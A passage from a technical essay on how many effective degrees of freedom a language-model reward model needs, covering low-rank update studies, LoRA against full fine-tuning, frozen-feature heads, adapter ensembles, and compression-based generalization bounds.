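The best evidence for the second claim comes from removing most of a finished update. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took reasoning models trained with full reinforcement learning, kept only the largest rank-1 component of each matrix's update, and scaled it up to match the size of the whole update. Adding these components to the original model recovered an average of about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance.

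That figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it has the same weakness as the 90% threshold for intrinsic dimension. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and the rank-1 version scored 79.2%, the ratio would be 99%, but the rank-1 version would have only 96% of the gain. That is still remarkable for such a small part of the update.

The rank-1 components changed almost linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could also predict the final components from early checkpoints. The predicted updates kept more than 96% of the final performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. A nearly straight path is more informative than low dimensionality alone, because a random walk wouldn't allow this kind of prediction.

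In the same experiments, Cai and colleagues repeated the test on models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by distillation (training on another model's outputs). These models needed many more components to recover their performance, and their updates were 10 to 100 times as large. Reward-model training is also supervised, so reward models may also need many more components.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models, although nothing in the training encouraged this. Training only those weights from the start produced almost the same model. The updates to nearly all the weight matrices were close to full rank. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cai and colleagues, because a matrix can have full rank and still have most of its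 useful content in one component, as in the example with 4,095 tiny components.

Fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights can still have many quantities to determine. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 5% of the weights is 350 million, more than 5,000 for each of the summarization comparisons. Some weights may also stay the same only because of rounding. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so it loses any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value.

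It may not even matter which weights change. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They tried 20 random selections that barely overlapped, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Performance dropped sharply only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Like the results for random subspaces, this is evidence that many small sets of directions contain a good solution, but it doesn't show which solution full fine-tuning finds.

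### How close these experiments come to reward models

The closest match to reward-model training is direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the seven algorithms that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. It trains on comparisons with a logistic loss, as a reward model does. But DPO trains a policy and calculates each response's score from the probabilities the policy gives to the response's tokens, instead of from a separate head.

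*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on written answers leaves only about 5% to 15% of weights unchanged, compared with 70% to 95% for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning is less similar to reward-model training, because a written answer gives the model a target for every token, whereas a comparison supplies a single label. Reward-model updates could resemble those of either method. The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers also learned from one label per example, but they are much smaller than most reward models and were trained for at least 32 epochs.

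This would be easy to check for any reward model with public weights. Researchers could subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and compute the rank and sparsity of the update without further training. They could then keep only the few largest components of each update matrix and measure accuracy and log loss on the training comparisons and on new ones. If the small components mostly store memorized labels, removing them should lower training accuracy but leave test accuracy about the same.

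### What the span of the gradients allows

We can work out exactly where gradient descent goes if the weights move so little that every score changes linearly with them. Malladi and colleagues studied language-model fine-tuning with this approximation in 2023. Let mᵢ be the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score in comparison i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of that difference at the pretrained weights. After an update Δ, the difference is approximately

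mᵢ + gᵢ · Δ.

Each training step adds a multiple of gᵢ for every comparison in the batch. After any number of steps, the update is therefore

Δ = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ,

where cᵢ is the total contribution of comparison i. With 30,000 comparisons and 6 billion weights, the update lies in a subspace of at most 30,000 dimensions, or 0.0005% of those available. (Adam, a common adaptive optimizer, rescales the step for each weight separately, so it can leave this subspace.)

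That limit still allows the model to fit every label. The new score difference for comparison j is

mⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢ (gᵢ · gⱼ).

The products gᵢ · gⱼ form an n × n matrix called the kernel. Each entry measures how much training on one comparison moves the prediction for another. If none of the gradients is a linear combination of the others, the kernel is invertible, and we can choose c₁ to cₙ to produce any n score differences, including ones that match shuffled labels.

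In a model with billions of weights, the gradients of separate comparisons are usually linearly independent. Comparisons from one ranking are an exception, because the gradient for A over C is the sum of the gradients for A over B and B over C.

A dimension of 30,000 can therefore help explain good predictions only if the kernel's eigenvalues also shrink quickly. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of score differences across the comparisons, and training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. With squared error instead of log loss, T steps of size η fit about 1 − e^(−ηλT) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. Log loss behaves similarly while the predicted probabilities are still near 50%.

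Suppose the 30,000 patterns have the eigenvalues below, and training stops when ηT = 1.

| Patterns | Eigenvalue of each | Share fitted | Equivalent number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 20 |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 126 |
| 29,780 | 0.01 | 1% | 296 |
| Total | | | about 440 |

Random label errors are spread evenly over all 30,000 patterns, so training has fitted only about 1.5% of the errors. If people's real preferences lie in the 20 strongest patterns, the model has learned those preferences almost completely. With ten times as many steps, it would fit about 10% of the errors and learn nothing more about preferences. The total in the last column is related to the effective dimension, and training longer acts like using a smaller λ.

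If all 30,000 eigenvalues are equal, the update still lies in a subspace of 30,000 dimensions, but the model learns preferences and errors at the same rate, so by the time it has learned 90% of the preferences, it has also fitted 90% of the errors.

Some evidence suggests that the eigenvalues fall off quickly. Adewuyi and colleagues estimate that the gradients in a 0.5-billion-parameter model had an effective rank of about 44 while it learned to sort names, but this was reinforcement learning on a simple task. A rapid fall is also not enough unless real preferences lie mostly in the strong patterns. In Song and colleagues' experiments, progress in later training came from outside the steepest directions.

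Researchers could measure both properties in a reward model by first training the head, since a random head would make the other weights' gradients partly random too, and then calculating the gradients for a few thousand comparisons. If the real labels lay mostly in the few hundred strongest patterns and shuffled labels did not, one epoch of full fine-tuning could learn the preferences while fitting little of the noise. If the real labels were spread as widely as the shuffled ones, the small gap would need another explanation. The result would be less reliable for a model whose gradients changed a lot during training, because the linear approximation would no longer hold.

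## Training reward models with low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change a model in any direction, so researchers must work out afterwards how many directions mattered, whereas a low-rank adapter restricts the update before training starts. Reward models trained with adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, predict new comparisons nearly as accurately as fully fine-tuned ones.

This is good evidence that a reward model needs only a tiny fraction of the degrees of freedom in full fine-tuning. But a rank-1 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has millions of trainable parameters, or dozens for each comparison in a typical dataset. It could still overfit badly, and the studies that compare adapters with full fine-tuning don't report the training accuracies needed to tell whether it does.

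### How LoRA works

Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in 2021 as a cheaper way to fine-tune large models. It treats each weight matrix separately. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the steps are:

1. Freeze W.
2. Create two thin matrices, A with r rows and k columns, and B with d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank.
3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training starts from the pretrained model.
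4. Run the network with W + (α/r)BA in place of W, where α is a fixed scale.
5. Train A and B by gradient descent on the ordinary loss.
6. After training, add (α/r)BA to W. The finished model is the same size as a fully fine-tuned one.

A reduces the layer's k-entry input vector to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the layer's d outputs. At rank 1, the adapter computes a single number from the input, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the output.

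Matrix A has r × k entries and matrix B has d × r, so the adapter trains r(d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 weights in the matrix.

Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which move information between tokens, and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, which process each token separately. The table shows how many trainable parameters the adapters have across the whole model, both in total and per comparison in a dataset of 30,000 comparisons.

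| Rank | Adapters on attention matrices only | Adapters on all seven matrices | All seven, per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 2.5 million | 83 |
| 4 | 4.2 million | 10.0 million | 333 |
| 16 | 16.8 million | 40.0 million | 1,333 |

The rank is therefore a poor guide to how many quantities the data have to determine. Random subspace training fixes the directions before it uses any labels, whereas LoRA fixes only the rank and learns the directions by adjusting A and B. Gradient descent can search all the rank-1 changes to a matrix for the one that best fits the training labels, including the wrong ones. The size of the dataset should be compared with the 2.5 million trainable parameters rather than with the rank.

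### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on several kinds of reward model. It used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, S (the largest), XS and XXS, and put adapters only on the attention matrices. In the largest model, adapter training updated less than 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Adapter training also needed only 43% to 74% of the peak memory, and this saving is the main reason developers use adapters.

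Three of the datasets contain pairs of responses. Anthropic's harmlessness data has 42,000 comparisons, and the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues have 92,000, including those held out for testing. SHP, where preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit comments, has about 349,000 training examples. The fourth dataset covers actions in Android apps. The table gives accuracy on held-out data.

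| Model | Training | Harmlessness | SHP | Reddit summaries | App actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | Full | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| | Rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| | Rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| | Rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| | Rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS | Full | 77.0% | 82.0% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| | Rank 8 | 76.8% | 82.6% | – | 89.2% |
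| | Rank 4 | – | 81.8% | 76.8% | 89.7% |
| PaLM 2 XXS | Full | 73.4% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| | Rank 8 | 72.5% | 79.3% | – | 87.1% |
| | Rank 4 | – | 77.8% | 73.2% | 85.8% |

With rank-1 adapters, PaLM 2 S scored 0.6 points lower on harmlessness, 2.3 lower on SHP and 1.5 lower on the summaries than with full fine-tuning. It kept 98%, 93% and 95% of full fine-tuning's gain over the 50% expected from guessing, so it meets even the stricter threshold of 90% of the gain on all three.

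Raising the rank made no clear difference. On harmlessness, rank 16 did worse than rank 1 and 4.1 points worse than rank 8. An adapter of rank 16 can represent any update that one of rank 8 can, so the drop must have come from the training, whether through overfitting, an unsuitable learning rate or chance. Sidahmed and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell which. Accuracy rose steadily with rank only on the app actions, and by just 1.4 points between rank 1 and rank 16. In a test with Gemini Pro on questions about images, adapters of ranks 1 to 32 all scored between 0.6 and 1.2 points below full fine-tuning, with no trend across ranks.

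The small drop in accuracy on SHP is probably real. If Sidahmed and colleagues used all of the roughly 18,400 test examples, the sampling error on an accuracy of 82% would be only about 0.3 points. Some of the drop may still come from the training settings, because adapters can be sensitive to the learning rate.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the learning rate can matter when comparing adapters with full fine-tuning. It reports results from training a classifier for unsafe prompts 15 times with each method. At learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and adapters averaged 82.6%. But the adapters scored 3.4 points lower at their chosen rate than at a quarter of it, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower, so better tuning could have reversed the order. Sidahmed and colleagues searched over learning rates, which makes their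 comparison fairer, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that an adapter lacks the capacity for a task.

They conclude that adapters come closer to full fine-tuning as models grow. The results on harmlessness and the summaries support this. On the summaries, rank-4 adapters are 2.2 points below full fine-tuning in the smallest model and 1.0 point above it in the largest. The results on SHP are mixed, and on the app actions the trend reverses, with adapters ahead in the two smaller models and behind in the largest. On the preference data, the smallest models did lose slightly more from using adapters instead of full fine-tuning, but three model sizes with one run each are too few to establish a general rule.

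### Why the rank makes so little difference

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, offers an explanation based on how much information the training data contain. It compares adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on instruction-following and reasoning data, after searching for the best learning rate in each case. High-rank adapters learned at almost the same speed as full fine-tuning throughout a single epoch. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity.

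A preference label carries at most one bit, while a language model's loss on typical training text is about one bit per token. By this measure, the labels on 30,000 comparisons contain no more information than 60 written responses of 500 tokens each.

The log loss gives a tighter estimate. Suppose we want to send the labels to someone who already has all the prompts and responses. Both sides could train the same reward model as the labels arrive and use its predictions to encode each new label in fewer bits. The total length of the encoded labels is the sum of the losses in the first epoch, which puts an upper limit on how much information a model would need to store to memorize them. With an average log loss of 0.6, the sum for 30,000 comparisons is 18,000 in natural-log units, or about 26,000 bits.

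According to Thinking Machines, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, roughly 230 times what it would take to memorize the labels. The 2-bit figure comes from long training on synthetic data, so an adapter trained for one epoch may store much less, but the margin is large.

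This explains why rank hardly mattered in Sidahmed and colleagues' experiments. Every adapter they tried probably had more than enough capacity. That also makes their result less informative about the intrinsic dimension of reward modeling. A rank-1 adapter should be enough if a good reward model needs 100 directions, but it might also be enough if the model needs 500,000. The experiment shows that the number of directions needed is small compared with billions, but not whether it is smaller than the number of comparisons.

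Testing that would require training fewer numbers than there are comparisons. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a method that could do this, LoRA-XS, which freezes the strongest r components of each pretrained matrix and trains only an r × r matrix that mixes them. In a model with the shape of Llama-2-7B, which has 224 of these matrices, rank 1 would train 224 numbers and rank 8 would train 14,336, or about one for every two comparisons in a set of 30,000. The directions come from the pretrained weights, so the labels can't influence them. TinyLoRA trains even fewer numbers. Running either method on preference data would come close to measuring intrinsic dimension, but with directions chosen from the model instead of at random.

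The position of the adapters matters as well as their size. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. A possible reason is that the feed-forward layers contain most of the weights, so they contribute most to the gradient products that determine how training on one example affects another. Without adapters there, training starts out differently from full fine-tuning. Sidahmed and colleagues used adapters only on the attention matrices, so their rank-1 reward models might have lost even less accuracy with the same number of parameters in the feed-forward layers.

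### Whether adapters overfit less

Researchers disagree about whether adapters overfit less than full fine-tuning. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* describes full fine-tuning as more prone to overfitting, and reports training adapters for two epochs but fully fine-tuning the largest model for only one. Sidahmed and colleagues list overfitting as a risk of any method that trains few parameters. Neither paper reports training accuracy for both methods, so neither claim is based on a measured generalization gap. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison for reward models either.

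Sidahmed and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which would also have hidden much of any overfitting. On harmlessness and the summaries, they trained for 5,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step, or 640,000 in total, which is about 15 passes through the harmlessness data and at least 7 through the summaries. If full fine-tuning had peaked after one pass and collapsed, while the adapter had stayed at its best for ten, the table could look the same. They say both methods converged in a similar number of steps, but they don't show how validation accuracy changed after its peak.

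*Regularizing Hidden States* held out 1% of the training comparisons and tracked the adapter-trained model's log loss on them. The loss leveled off in the second epoch and did not improve in the third. By contrast, extra epochs quickly worsened validation loss in Ouyang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model.

This difference may come from the learning rate and dropout rather than the rank of the adapter. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* used a learning rate of 0.00001 for its adapters. Sidahmed and colleagues got their best results on harmlessness and the summaries with rates 10 to 20 times higher, although they used larger batches. Thinking Machines also found that adapters generally work best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. At a low rate, a model fits the labels more slowly, whatever the number of parameters. The paper's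 adapters also had dropout, which randomly blocks some of their inputs during training and is a common defense against overfitting.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested adapters on tasks other than reward modeling. They matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks they were trained for, across a range of models and numbers of epochs, but log loss on validation data still got worse as training repeated the same examples. Equal task scores therefore don't show that the two methods overfit equally.

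Researchers now commonly train adapters that have far more parameters than there are comparisons in the training data. *AdaJudge* (2026), for example, used LoRA to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs. Scoring the training pairs again with such a model and with a fully fine-tuned version would show which has the larger gap between training and held-out performance. The comparison would be fair only if each method had its own well-tuned learning rate, and it should cover log loss as well as accuracy.

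### Reward heads on frozen features

Another way to restrict training is to freeze the whole network and train only the reward head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* compared this with training the network as well, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons from the same source, repeating the earlier result for 8,000 training comparisons and adding results for larger datasets.

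| Training comparisons | Head only | Network and head | Head's share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 76% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 74% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62% |

The two larger runs in the third column used adapters of rank 32. The 8,000-comparison run probably did too, since the paper mentions full fine-tuning only for one larger model.

Training on fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, all of it gained by 40,000 comparisons. If the head had been badly overfitting at that point, ten times as many comparisons should have helped. Its generalization gap in accuracy was therefore probably small by then, and the pretrained features probably limited its accuracy. The model was still wrong more than a third of the time, so the small gap did not make it a useful reward model.

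The adapter improved by about 1.0 to 1.2 points with each doubling of the data, close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues found with full fine-tuning, so adapters don't seem to make up for having too few comparisons. The results also suggest that the number of useful directions depends on the amount of data. The head alone could achieve about three quarters of the gain with 8,000 comparisons, but 62% with 400,000, where the data supported finer distinctions that the frozen features couldn't express.

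A shortage of parameters can't explain the head's weakness. The head was a small nonlinear network instead of the usual single layer of weights. If it had the same shape as the paper's default nonlinear head, with 1,024 hidden units, it had about 2.1 million weights, more than 50 for each of the 40,000 comparisons. A rank-1 adapter on all of Llama-2-7B's layers has only slightly more. But an adapter can change how the base model computes its final features, while the head can only recombine them.

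Frozen features can be enough for a narrower task. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, used text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, to predict which of two statements a participant in an online deliberation would rate higher. One method left the embeddings frozen and learned only a projection, a linear map from each embedding to a short list of numbers. It predicts that a participant will prefer the statement whose projection is closer to that of the participant's own text. When votes on the same topic were available for training, this method did better than tuning the embedding model. People's views on a single topic such as abortion may differ along only a few directions, whereas a reward model has to judge answers to every kind of question. The projection also had an advantage in the comparison because it learned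 from votes on the topic, while the tuned model learned from artificial examples.

The same experiments show that frozen features can predict preferences for the wrong reason. Without training on preferences, Blair and colleagues first scored statements by how similar their embeddings were to that of the participant's own text. One widely used model chose the preferred statement 57.8% of the time. They then wrote harder examples, in which one statement reused the participant's words but took the opposite position, and the other agreed in different words. The same model's accuracy fell to 8.2%. It had done better earlier mostly because people who agree tend to use similar language. A head trained on frozen features could rely on the same kind of shortcut and still score well on new comparisons from the same source.

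### Ensembles of adapters

Adapters also make it easier to train several reward models and average their scores, because the models can share one frozen network and each needs only its own adapter and head. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes, so how much it helps indicates how closely the data determine the solution.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* trained three adapter-based reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The next table compares the accuracy of a single model with that of the three averaged. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are preference tests with prompts and responses unlike those in the training data.

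| Training comparisons | Test | One model | Three averaged | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Same source | 68.8% | 69.9% | 1.1 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 1.9 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 2.0 |
| 400,000 | Same source | 72.1% | 72.8% | 0.7 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 3.4 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 2.5 |

Averaging helped slightly on new comparisons from the same source, and it helped less with more data. The test set has 8,000 comparisons, so chance can move each accuracy by about half a point, and the smaller gain may be partly luck. The gains on the other two tests were larger, and they grew when the models had ten times as much training data.

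One explanation is that the comparisons determine fairly well how an adapter ranks similar responses, but its rankings of unfamiliar ones depend partly on the random seed. The three adapters would then agree along directions that affect the training data and differ along directions that affect only the new tests. The evidence is limited to three seeds and one kind of model. Measuring how often the three models disagreed on each test would be more direct, since averaging can improve accuracy by different amounts even when the models disagree equally often.

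## What a low dimension implies for the gap between training and test error

If a reward model's update can be written down in a few bits, the model's test error is unlikely to be much higher than its training error, no matter how many weights the update changes. The provable bound on test error is useful only when the update takes very few bits to describe. With 30,000 comparisons and a training error of 30%, a reward model could have about 216 trained numbers at ordinary precision before the bound became vacuous.

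Error here means the share of comparisons a model ranks wrongly, so test error minus training error is the generalization gap in accuracy.

### From a short description to a small gap

Start with a single reward model that someone chose before collecting any comparisons. Its error on n independent comparisons should be close to its error on new ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two differ by much:

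P(test error − training error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

With 30,000 comparisons, the chance of a gap of two percentage points or more is below one in ten billion.

Training breaks this argument because it picks the model after seeing the comparisons, and it may pick one whose training error is misleadingly low. The union bound deals with this problem. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If K bits are enough to write down the update, there are at most 2^K possible updates, so the chance that any of them has a gap of t or more is at most 2^K e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

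gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all 2^K models at once, including whichever one training produces. It holds regardless of how training works or how many weights the update changes.

Counting bits also works for the sine classifier, whose single parameter needs about 1,000 bits to fit 1,000 coin flips. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.59. The true gap is 0.50, because the classifier makes no errors on the training labels and gets half of the new ones wrong.

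### Why the pretrained weights are free

The K bits identify one update in a list that was fixed before the comparisons existed. The list can depend on anything else fixed by then, including the pretrained weights, the model's architecture and the random map that turns d numbers into a change of all the weights. Anyone who has these needs only the K bits to rebuild the fine-tuned model. Better pretraining makes the list more likely to contain a good reward model without making the list longer.

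This argument fails if the pretraining text included the comparisons, because the list would then depend on them. Any choice developers make by looking at the comparisons also adds bits, though usually not many. Picking the best of 16 pretrained models adds 4 bits, and picking the best of 100 values of d adds about 7.

### The theorem for random subspaces

Aghajanyan and colleagues state the result in terms of dimension. For a model trained in a random subspace with d numbers and m examples, with high probability,

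test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m)),

where O means "up to a constant factor".

Their proof uses a theorem about compressible classifiers that Arora and colleagues published in 2018. A classifier is compressible if a simpler one, described by d numbers and a "helper string" fixed in advance, gives nearly the same outputs on every training example. If each number can take r different values, the gap is at most of order √(d log r / m). A model trained in a random subspace meets this condition exactly, because its d numbers describe it completely once the helper string is given. The helper string consists of the pretrained weights and the random seed that generates the map. The number format fixes r, so log r is a constant that the O notation leaves out.

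At 16 bits per number, the bound is about 2.35√(d/n), so one comparison per trained number is far too few. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.20 takes about 139 comparisons per number.

The theorem covers only models trained inside the subspace. Even if a subspace model agreed with a fully fine-tuned reward model on every training comparison, the two could disagree on new comparisons, so a guarantee for the subspace model would not carry over to the fully fine-tuned one.

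### The bound for 30,000 comparisons

The table applies the bound with n = 30,000, δ = 0.05 and 16 bits per number. The first three dimensions come from other tasks.

| Trained numbers | Where the figure comes from | Bits | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Reinforcement learning on math problems | 208 | 0.05 |
| 207 | RoBERTa-Large judging paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,312 | 0.20 |
| 774 | RoBERTa-Large judging duplicate questions (QQP) | 12,384 | 0.38 |
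| 4,096 | A linear reward head | 65,536 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 million | A rank-1 adapter for Llama-2-7B | 40 million | 21.5 |

No gap can be larger than 1, so the bound for the rank-1 adapter is uninformative. The other bounds are useful only if training error plus the bound on the gap is below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. For a reward model with a training error of 30%, the bound on the gap must be below 20 points, which limits K to about 3,460 bits, or 216 numbers. The bound on test error is 49.6% with 207 numbers, barely better than guessing, and 68% with 774.

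Even this result for 207 numbers is too optimistic, because it combines a dimension from one model with an accuracy from another. The figure of 207 is a d90, and a reward model that reaches 70% accuracy with full fine-tuning would reach only about 63% at its d90. If its training accuracy is also about 63%, its training error is 37%, which is only 13 points below the 50% error of random guessing. The bound on test error then stays below 50% only up to about 1,460 bits, or 91 numbers. With 207 numbers, the bound is 56.6%, which is vacuous.

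Label noise makes the bound harder to tighten. If a model described by 207 numbers ranked every training comparison correctly, a tighter version of the bound would limit its test error to about (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, or 8%. But a reward model that learns people's preferences without memorizing noise will have a substantial training error. At a training error of 30%, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one lowers the bound only from 49.6% to 49.3%.

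### What a vacuous bound leaves open

The true gap can be much smaller than the bound. Two models with nearly the same weights rank most comparisons the same way and tend to fail together, but the union bound adds up the 2^K chances of failure as if they never overlapped. Akaike's formula estimates the typical gap instead of the worst plausible one. It predicts a gap in log loss of 0.007 for 207 numbers and 0.026 for 774. This estimate shows why a low dimension could keep overfitting small even where the bound is vacuous, though it doesn't guarantee that it will.

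A developer who only wants a guarantee can get one much more easily from a held-out set. If training never uses a set of 1,000 comparisons, K is zero for that set, and there is a 95% chance that the true error is no more than 3.9 points above the error measured on it. This works for any reward model, including a fully fine-tuned one. The reason to study description length is to explain why training error predicts test error at all, which a held-out set can't do.

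### Spending fewer bits

Rounding each of the 207 numbers from 16 bits to 4 reduces the total to 828 bits and the bound on the gap between training and test error to 0.10. If the training error stays at 37% after rounding, the bound on test error would be about 47%.

Arithmetic coding saves more space by giving common values shorter codes. If each number can take 11 values, 90% of the numbers are zero, and the rest are spread evenly over the other ten values, the average code length is about 0.8 bits per number.

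We can generalize this by giving each possible model h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the comparisons. If the proof allows each model a failure probability of δP(h) instead of an equal share, the total is still at most δ, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces K ln 2 in the bound. Models with higher prior probability then get tighter guarantees.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the same idea to choosing a prompt for a language model. For example, a 100-token instruction takes about 1,660 bits to specify if all 100,000 possible tokens are equally likely at each position, which gives a gap of 0.14 with 30,000 examples. If the prior instead comes from a language model under which ordinary English takes about 3 bits per token, the instruction takes about 300 bits and the gap is 0.06.

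PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from a single model to a probability distribution Q over models. They limit the average error of models drawn from Q, and the cost is KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution for each trained number, and Q is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The cost per number is

KL = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − 2 ln s).

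If the predictions depend sharply on a number, s has to be small. With μ = 1 and s = 0.1, the divergence of Q from P is 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. Q can stay the same as P, with zero divergence, if the predictions hardly depend on the number. The total therefore counts a direction only to the extent that the data determine it, as the effective dimension does. At 3.3 bits each, 207 numbers would give a gap of about 0.09.

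In principle, a PAC-Bayes bound can also cover full fine-tuning. Suppose P adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pretrained weight, and Q adds the same amount of noise to every fine-tuned weight. The cost is then

KL = ‖Δ‖² / (2σ²),

where Δ is the update, and this doesn't depend on the number of weights. For a gap of 0.10 with 30,000 comparisons, the update can be about 34σ long. But in a model with 6.7 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 82,000σ. The reward model would have to stay accurate under random noise about 2,400 times as long as its whole update. Researchers could test this on any reward model with public weights, although the guarantee would cover only the noisy version.

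Many published bounds share this weakness. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017 by searching for a good distribution Q. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reviews later work and notes that most of these bounds cover only noisy networks, and that the good ones usually require compressing the model first.

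### Bounds computed for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published result to a bound for a reward model. Their method, SubLoRA, combines low-rank adapters with random subspace training. A fixed random map turns d trained numbers into the entries of all the adapter matrices. Near the end of training, they round the d numbers to a few learned values and compress them with arithmetic coding. They also count the bits needed to record choices such as d and the adapter's rank.

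In one experiment, GPT-2 was fine-tuned for five epochs with 30,000 trainable parameters on two classification tasks, QQP and CoLA. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. A randomly initialized copy of the network was trained the same way.

| Task | Bound on test error, pretrained | Bound on test error, random start | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 35.27% | 71.72% | 50% |
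| CoLA | 38.89% | 53.42% | 50% |

The two versions had the same number of trained parameters, but only the pretrained one had a non-vacuous bound, because it started from pretrained weights that don't add to the bound's complexity term.

The CoLA result also shows that description length matters more than dimension. CoLA has about 8,500 training sentences, far fewer than the 30,000 trained numbers. For the bound to be 38.89%, the compressed update must have taken fewer than about 3,800 bits, or roughly an eighth of a bit per trained number. A reward model with more trained numbers than comparisons could therefore still have a useful guarantee if its update compressed well enough.

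However, a 50% error is easy to beat on these tasks. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepts everything has an error of about 30%, which is below the bound. On QQP, always answering "not a duplicate" gives an error of about 37%, slightly above the bound. Preference data doesn't have this problem if the order of the two responses is random, because always choosing the first response is then right half the time.

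Lotfi and colleagues also used SubLoRA to train the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on ordinary text. They could guarantee that it predicts the next token wrongly at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Adapters without the random subspace gave a vacuous bound. But the guarantee covered a much worse model than the one people would use. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2.

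Hoeffding's inequality only applies to losses with a limited range, and log loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess to keep every probability away from zero. For a reward model, each probability p could be replaced with 0.9p + 0.05, which keeps the loss between 0.05 and 3.00. The limit on the gap in log loss is then 2.94 times the limit on the gap in error, or about 0.15 for 13 trained numbers. A training log loss of 0.60 is only 0.09 lower than that of guessing at even odds, so with this much smoothing the bound would be vacuous even for 13 trained numbers.

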